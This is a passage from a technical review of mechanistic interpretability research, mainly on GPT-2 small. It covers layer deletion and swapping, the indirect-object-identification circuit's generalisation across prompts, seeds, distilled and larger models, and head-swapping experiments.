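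Researchers have since looked for simpler ways to remove normalisation. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) phases it out on one schedule for the whole network instead of layer by layer. By default, the method keeps the final normalisation to hold the vectors at a steady scale, so direct logit attribution would still be approximate in such a model.

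### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) changed the network without retraining it, so the weights had no chance to adapt. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the stream passed unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. In the other they swapped two neighbouring layers, so that layer 6, for example, ran before layer 5. They ran both experiments throughout the four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model on text from the Pile.

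Across both families, the top prediction stayed the same for 72 to 95% of tokens. The paper shows the results for GPT-2 small only as curves. That range evidently excludes the first layer, since deleting or moving it ruined every model. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Swapping the last two layers was also disastrous in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

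Belrose and colleagues had found the same exception in 2023 when they deleted single layers from a transformer. Only deleting the first layer had a large effect, and deleting any other raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Earlier work had found a similar pattern in ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add their outputs to a running sum.

Lad and colleagues explain the exception by treating the first layer as an extension of the embedding, much as others treat the first MLP. Without this layer, the later layers receive vectors unlike those they received in training. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of repeating one, which is consistent with a loss of information about the current word. But Lad and colleagues go too far in describing the layer as a function of the current token alone, because head 0.1 in GPT-2 small's first layer attends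 from the second "John" to the first.

### Four proposed stages

Models tolerate changes to the middle layers much better than changes to the first. Lad and colleagues therefore proposed that language models work in four overlapping stages. They later extended the evidence to 16 models, including some from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
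| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Probes for a word's sense do best in the middle layers, while the logit lens still shows uncertain predictions |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that strongly promote a few tokens appear from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress a few tokens become common near the end |

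The evidence shows more clearly that layers differ with depth than what each stage does. The probe for word sense, for instance, successfully detected whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, but as with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hatua's later patching experiments on sentiment in GPT-2 small gave little support for this stage, since the effect of context never peaked in layers 4 to 7.

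For the later stages, the researchers sorted neurons by their output weights. A neuron counts as a prediction neuron if those weights raise a few tokens' logits far more than the rest, and as a suppression neuron if they lower a few. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network, and the logit lens output approaches the final prediction fastest where they are becoming more common. GPT-2 has relatively few neurons of either type. The best Phi models have five to eight times as many per layer, with nearly 15% prediction and 25% suppression neurons.

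Repeating layers gives more direct evidence for sharpening. Lad and colleagues repeated each layer once in a block of five. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those 80 to 90% of the way through also improved benchmark scores. But a late layer that only promotes the likely answer, without removing anything, would have the same effect if it ran twice. The method is also coarse for GPT-2 small, where five layers are almost half of the network.

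### Why tolerance of swapping is weak evidence of refinement

It is tempting to conclude that each middle layer slightly improves the same guess, so their order hardly matters. Writing out the swap shows why this doesn't follow. Let a(x) and b(x) be what two neighbouring layers add to a stream x. Then

normal order: x + a(x) + b(x + a(x))

swapped: x + b(x) + a(x + b(x))

If neither layer's output depends much on what the other adds, both orders give roughly x + a(x) + b(x). This is true of two layers that refine the same guess, and also of two that do unrelated things, such as tracking quotation marks and matching verbs to subjects. A successful swap is therefore evidence that neighbouring layers are mostly independent. Deletion does more harm because it removes a(x).

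Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested more directly whether two layers do the same thing. The test overwrites one layer with a copy of the other, in each direction, and takes the larger KL divergence from the original predictions. In GPT-2 medium, copying between layers 4 and 5 gave a divergence of only 0.036, while copying between layers 0 and 1 gave 2.60. Garcia reports that the other 22 neighbouring pairs all stayed below 0.10, but also that every pair involving the last layer was above 2.0. These two claims contradict each other for the last two layers.

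Garcia suggests that the middle layers repeat approximately the same refinement. Each might instead have so little effect on a typical token that almost any replacement would work. Deleting only layer 5, 13 or 15 of GPT-2 medium raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4% respectively. Deleting all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 18% expected from compounding the separate increases. The layers therefore seem to partly compensate for one another, which makes each look less important when it is deleted alone.

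The two kinds of test can also disagree, so whether even whole layers count as interchangeable depends on the test. When Garcia used each test to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 10% with the layers chosen by swapping and by 48% with those chosen by copying. On Llama 3.1 8B, the increases were 40% and 39%.

Averages over ordinary text can also hide a behaviour that depends on layer order. In GPT-2 small, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 rely partly on heads 8.6 and 8.10 to steer them away from the repeated name. If layers 8 and 9 were swapped, the name movers would run before those two heads, and only the steering heads in layer 7 could still guide them. Accuracy on IOI should then fall, even if most other predictions hold up. IOI sentences are rare enough that this would barely change an average over a million tokens of the Pile.

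## Whether the findings hold for other prompts, seeds and models

Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit from 15 sentence templates and one set of weights. Later researchers have asked whether their account holds for other wordings and for models other than GPT-2 small.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise the published account as a three-step algorithm. The model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. This rule gives no answer if both names occur twice, so they tested two new types of sentence:

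- DoubleIO adds "Mary was happy" after the opening clause of an ordinary IOI sentence, so "John" and "Mary" both occur twice.
- TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times.

The right answer is still "Mary". Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the full model and seen more errors. Nainani and colleagues also ran the 26-head circuit by itself, with the other heads mean-ablated, on 200 prompts of each type. These are the mean logit differences:

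| Sentence type | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model's preference for "Mary" weakens as the name is repeated, to odds of about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO and 3 to 1 on TripleIO. Under its stated algorithm, the circuit should be unable to choose between the names on DoubleIO and should choose "John" on TripleIO, where "Mary" is the most repeated name. But the circuit's preference for "Mary" hardly changes, and it does better than the full model.

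The reason is how researchers test a circuit. The published circuit uses its duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because the original sentences repeated no other name. When researchers run the circuit alone, they ablate those heads everywhere else, including at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then get no signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so they can only suppress "John", the wrong name, and the test setup itself leads the circuit to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention.

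The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary". Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attend to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

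Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the new sentences. The same heads had the largest effects, and no new head had an effect close to those of the name movers. The old circuit lacked the connections that bring in the extra mentions of "Mary". Adding 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110 lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.62 and 0.97, or 77% and 79% of the model's.

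The new circuits reportedly share 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one. Those percentages follow from the procedure, which kept all 110 of the old circuit's connections and only added more. The path patching is better evidence of reuse, because it could have identified different heads but found the same ones. The new circuits explain less of the model's behaviour than the original circuit does on the original sentences.

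It is less clear how the model selects which repeated name to reject. Word order matters, since the full model's logit difference is 2.8 when "Mary" comes first in the sentence and 1.2 when "John" does. Head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues suspect that it helps determine which name is rejected. The heads therefore carried over to the new sentences, but the three-step algorithm described them too simply.

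### When the wording decides the result

A different task shows how much an intervention's effect can depend on the prompt. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple", and it nearly always copies. When they multiplied the attention from the last token to "Google" by five in heads 10.7 and 11.10, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

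These two heads are the negative name movers of the IOI circuit. Copy suppression would explain the result, because a head that lowers the logit of the word it attends to should lower it further when it attends to that word more.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* reproduces this on GPT-2 small and then varies the prompts. One variant changes the opening word, and another turns the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives the share of factual answers among prompts that the model completed with one of the two candidate words.

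| Prompt | Unaltered model | Attention multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Question format | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Rewording the prompt as a question helped about as much as the intervention did. The 94% figure makes the result look better than it was, because it leaves out the answers that were neither candidate. These were about a third of the 4,329 answers to the altered question prompts, and the factual word made up only 64% of the total. The large share of other answers also fits copy suppression, which makes "Google" less likely without specifically promoting "Apple".

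The intervention's effect also varied by subject matter. It made factual answers the majority for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecommunications, but in all other categories the model still mostly copied the false word. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of the product names in them, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. Ortu and colleagues had also concluded that early layers store the factual answer at the subject's position, but in GPT-2 small this may only reflect the subjects whose names contain the answer.

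### What would count as the same circuit

Comparing two models is harder than comparing two prompts, because heads can't be matched by number. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a name mover at 9.6 again if GPT-2 small is retrained. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways a finding about one model could hold for another. The examples here apply them to IOI.

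| Axis | What the models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both have heads that copy names |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the components appear | Both acquire these heads after a similar number of tokens |
| Positional | The components' absolute or relative depth | Both have them about three-quarters of the way up |
| Relational | How the components interact | In both, earlier heads steer the name movers |
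| Configurational | The region of weight or activation space that the components occupy | The name movers' weights have a similar geometry |

Trott treats a match on the functional axis as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Evidence on the other axes can strengthen that claim or show its limits.

Trott argues that even if researchers can use automated circuit search on each new model, they would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another. Trott adds that being able to predict the resemblance would be a sign of progress.

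Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in a set of short stories. At every size, strong previous-token heads appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In larger models, these heads appeared slightly earlier and became stronger.

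The location of previous-token heads was less predictable, and often differed even between models that differed only in seed. These heads are therefore consistent across models on the developmental axis but much less so on the positional one. Trott measured only where they attend, so the functional axis remains untested. Previous-token heads are also among the simplest heads, and a longer chain such as the IOI circuit could vary more.

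### Five retrained copies of GPT-2 small

Stanford's Mistral project trained five GPT-2 small models from different random seeds, so a finding can be checked across seeds at the same model size. Each model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads per layer and was trained for 400,000 steps.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for individual neurons that recur across models trained from different seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. These neurons were usually easy to interpret. Because so few neurons recur, a claim about one particular neuron in GPT-2 small will probably not apply to a retrained copy. The models could still represent the same things, since two models could spread the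 same feature over different combinations of neurons.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* also reports its head-swapping experiment on the five copies, again with IOI sentences. Each swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The two sentences in a pair differ only in which name is repeated, so a swap succeeds if it makes the model rank the other name higher. A set's score is the share of 2,048 pairs in which the swap succeeds.

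A model "needs" three heads at a threshold of 0.9 if some set of three heads scores above 0.9 and no smaller set does. This count is the smallest number of heads that can carry the answer from one sentence to the other. More heads may take part in the task, because every other head and MLP keeps running and may do essential work that is the same for both sentences.

All six models rank the right name above the wrong one in 98.9 to 99.8% of sentences, but they differ in how many heads they need. The table gives the best score among sets of heads of each size.

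| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

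In GPT-2 small, the three heads are all S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name. In each copy, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs scores above 0.9, and it pairs a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10. The layer 8 head might do the steering and the later head the copying, but the experiment doesn't identify their roles. All the models have an important head in layer 8, so the positions roughly match, but it is only a guess that the heads do the same job.

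Small changes in score can change the counts of two and three heads. GPT-2 small clears the threshold by half a percentage point, which is less than the standard error for a sample of 2,048 pairs, so a new sample could put it at four heads. Two of the copies are just as close to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, three copies need two heads and two need three, although these models differ only in their seeds. During the second half of its training, the seed 21 model goes from two heads to three and back to two, while its best pair's score stays between 0.937 and 0.963 and its accuracy between 98.5% and 99.2%.

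The gap between the original and the copies doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The best pair scores 0.466 in GPT-2 small and at least 0.905 in every copy, so the original spreads this signal over more heads. The random seed is an unlikely cause, since all five seeds gave high scores. The copies also differ from the original in their training text, training recipe and scaling of attention scores, and any of these could be the cause.

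### Fewer layers

DistilGPT-2 has the same width as GPT-2 small but only six layers. Its developers initialized it with every other layer of GPT-2 small and trained it to imitate the larger model's predictions. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested both models on IOI and greater-than, with 1,000 prompts for each task.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
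| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability of a later year | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 33.0 | 49.3 |

On IOI, DistilGPT-2 scores below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, so it picks the wrong one more often than the right one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, without testing it, that the model favours names it has seen more often. They found no head in DistilGPT-2 that acts as a name mover. The largest direct contribution of any of its layers to the right name was 0.017, compared with 2.74 for layer 9 of GPT-2 small.

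The greater-than findings held up much better. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small attends to the start year, and head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. The layers that contribute most to the answer are 9 and 10 in GPT-2 small and 4 and 5 in DistilGPT-2.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as active remapping by the smaller model, but inheritance may be a simpler explanation. Layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 corresponds to layer 9 of GPT-2 small in relative depth, and the head has the same number within its layer in both models. If DistilGPT-2's layer 4 began as a copy of layer 9, head 4.1 had its pattern before distillation started, and training only had to preserve it. Under either explanation, the head kept its function and relative position. They did not verify the rest of the circuit.

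They propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the smaller model's depth, and that the IOI circuit has too many steps. Part of their evidence is that patching the early IOI heads in DistilGPT-2 hardly helped. But they chose those heads by number, treating DistilGPT-2's head 3.0, for example, as the counterpart of GPT-2 small's head 3.0. Their own measurements show that the two models' later layers match much better by relative depth than by number. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, DistilGPT-2's last layer scores 0.79 against GPT-2 small's last layer and 0.31 against its layer 5, which has the same number. The patching may therefore have tested the wrong heads, although DistilGPT-2 does fail the task.

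### IOI with two heads

A one-layer model can do a simplified version of the task, so depth can't be the whole explanation. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced IOI to five symbols: a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of those names, and a marker after which the model must give the other name. With six possible names, there are 60 sequences. The models had no MLPs or LayerNorm, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

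With one attention head, the model gave each of the two names about half of the probability. With two heads, it was always right. The first head attends to both names in the opening pair and writes roughly their sum. The second attends to the repeated name and to the one that occurs only once, and writes roughly their difference:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name cancels out. The measured vectors only approximate this, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

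The new two-head model does the same task as GPT-2 small, but with different components and different relations between them. GPT-2 small passes information through several groups of heads in turn. The new model's two heads can't pass information to each other because they are in the same layer, and the second head's attention already depends on which name is repeated. A version with two layers of one head each did pass information between layers, mainly through queries and keys.

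Adhikari argues that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same components have to serve many tasks. The simplified task also leaves out much of what makes IOI hard. The names always occur in the same places, and a model trained without position vectors got only about 70% right. Each training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the model couldn't be tested on unseen ones. The result shows that excluding a repeated name doesn't inherently take many layers, but not that a two-head circuit could handle English sentences of varying length.

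### Larger and newer models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium in their 2022 paper. As in GPT-2 small, path patching found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the last step of the algorithm carried over only in part.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, then traced a second task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads. Adjusting four middle-layer heads to behave as they do on IOI raised the model's accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that components carry over between tasks within one model, and it is consistent with the overlap between the IOI and acronym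 circuits in GPT-2 small.

Across models, a circuit's algorithm seems to be more stable than the heads that carry it out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott's summary, the circuits developed similarly in all sizes, and several kinds of specialised circuit began to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also found that different heads could take over a role during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

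All the Pythia models share one design and one training set, so this consistency may not extend to other families. Conmy observed that a GPT-Neo model the size of GPT-2 small solves IOI through a composition of MLPs, which suggests that the consistency doesn't always hold across families.

The "Redefine" experiments compare three model families. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* confirms the main results on both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In both models, attention blocks contribute more than MLPs to the choice between the copied and the factual word, and a few heads in the later layers largely determine it (10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small; 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8 in Pythia). These heads match across the two models in function and, loosely, in position.

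Llama 3.1 8B is close to Pythia 6.9B in size but gave different results. The two words still compete, but only one head, 27.20, strongly favours the copied word, while support for the factual word is spread across several heads. Switching off 27.20 or multiplying the attention of the two strongest factual heads by five had only a mild effect, raising the share of factual answers from 15% to at most 22%. The logit lens showed almost nothing for either word in the first 15 layers, and about half of each word's final logit appeared in the last layer.

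Llama may divide the work among more heads. Alternatively, the logit lens, which the experimenters used to choose which heads to alter, may have missed the important ones. In that case, even the method didn't fully transfer to Llama, and the experiment would provide little evidence about Llama's mechanism.

The interchange interventions avoid this problem because they don't use a lens. *Same behavior, different mechanism* also applies them to seven instruction-tuned models. A search first proposed promising sets of heads. The experimenters then tested those sets on new sentence pairs until the evidence was strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%. A separate test ruled out single heads and, in the models with fewer heads, pairs. These are the resulting limits for IOI at a threshold of 0.9:

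| Model | Attention heads | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 480 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3 to 5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 768 | 2 to 4 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | 2 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 3 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 2 to 7 |

Even in the largest of these models, swapping at most seven of the 784 heads at the last token is enough to change the answer more than 90% of the time. The ranges for the number of heads needed are too wide to show whether it grows with model size. On a task about capital cities, where some limits are exact, Qwen2.5 needs three heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion.

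The method carried over from GPT-2 small, and so did the finding that a few heads can carry the answer. It would take path patching or an analysis of their weights to tell whether these are S-inhibition heads, name movers or something else. The small sets of heads also make it more plausible that the logit lens missed important heads in Llama, though Llama wasn't among the seven models and the tasks were different. Running the same swaps on Llama with the "Redefine" prompts would test this directly.
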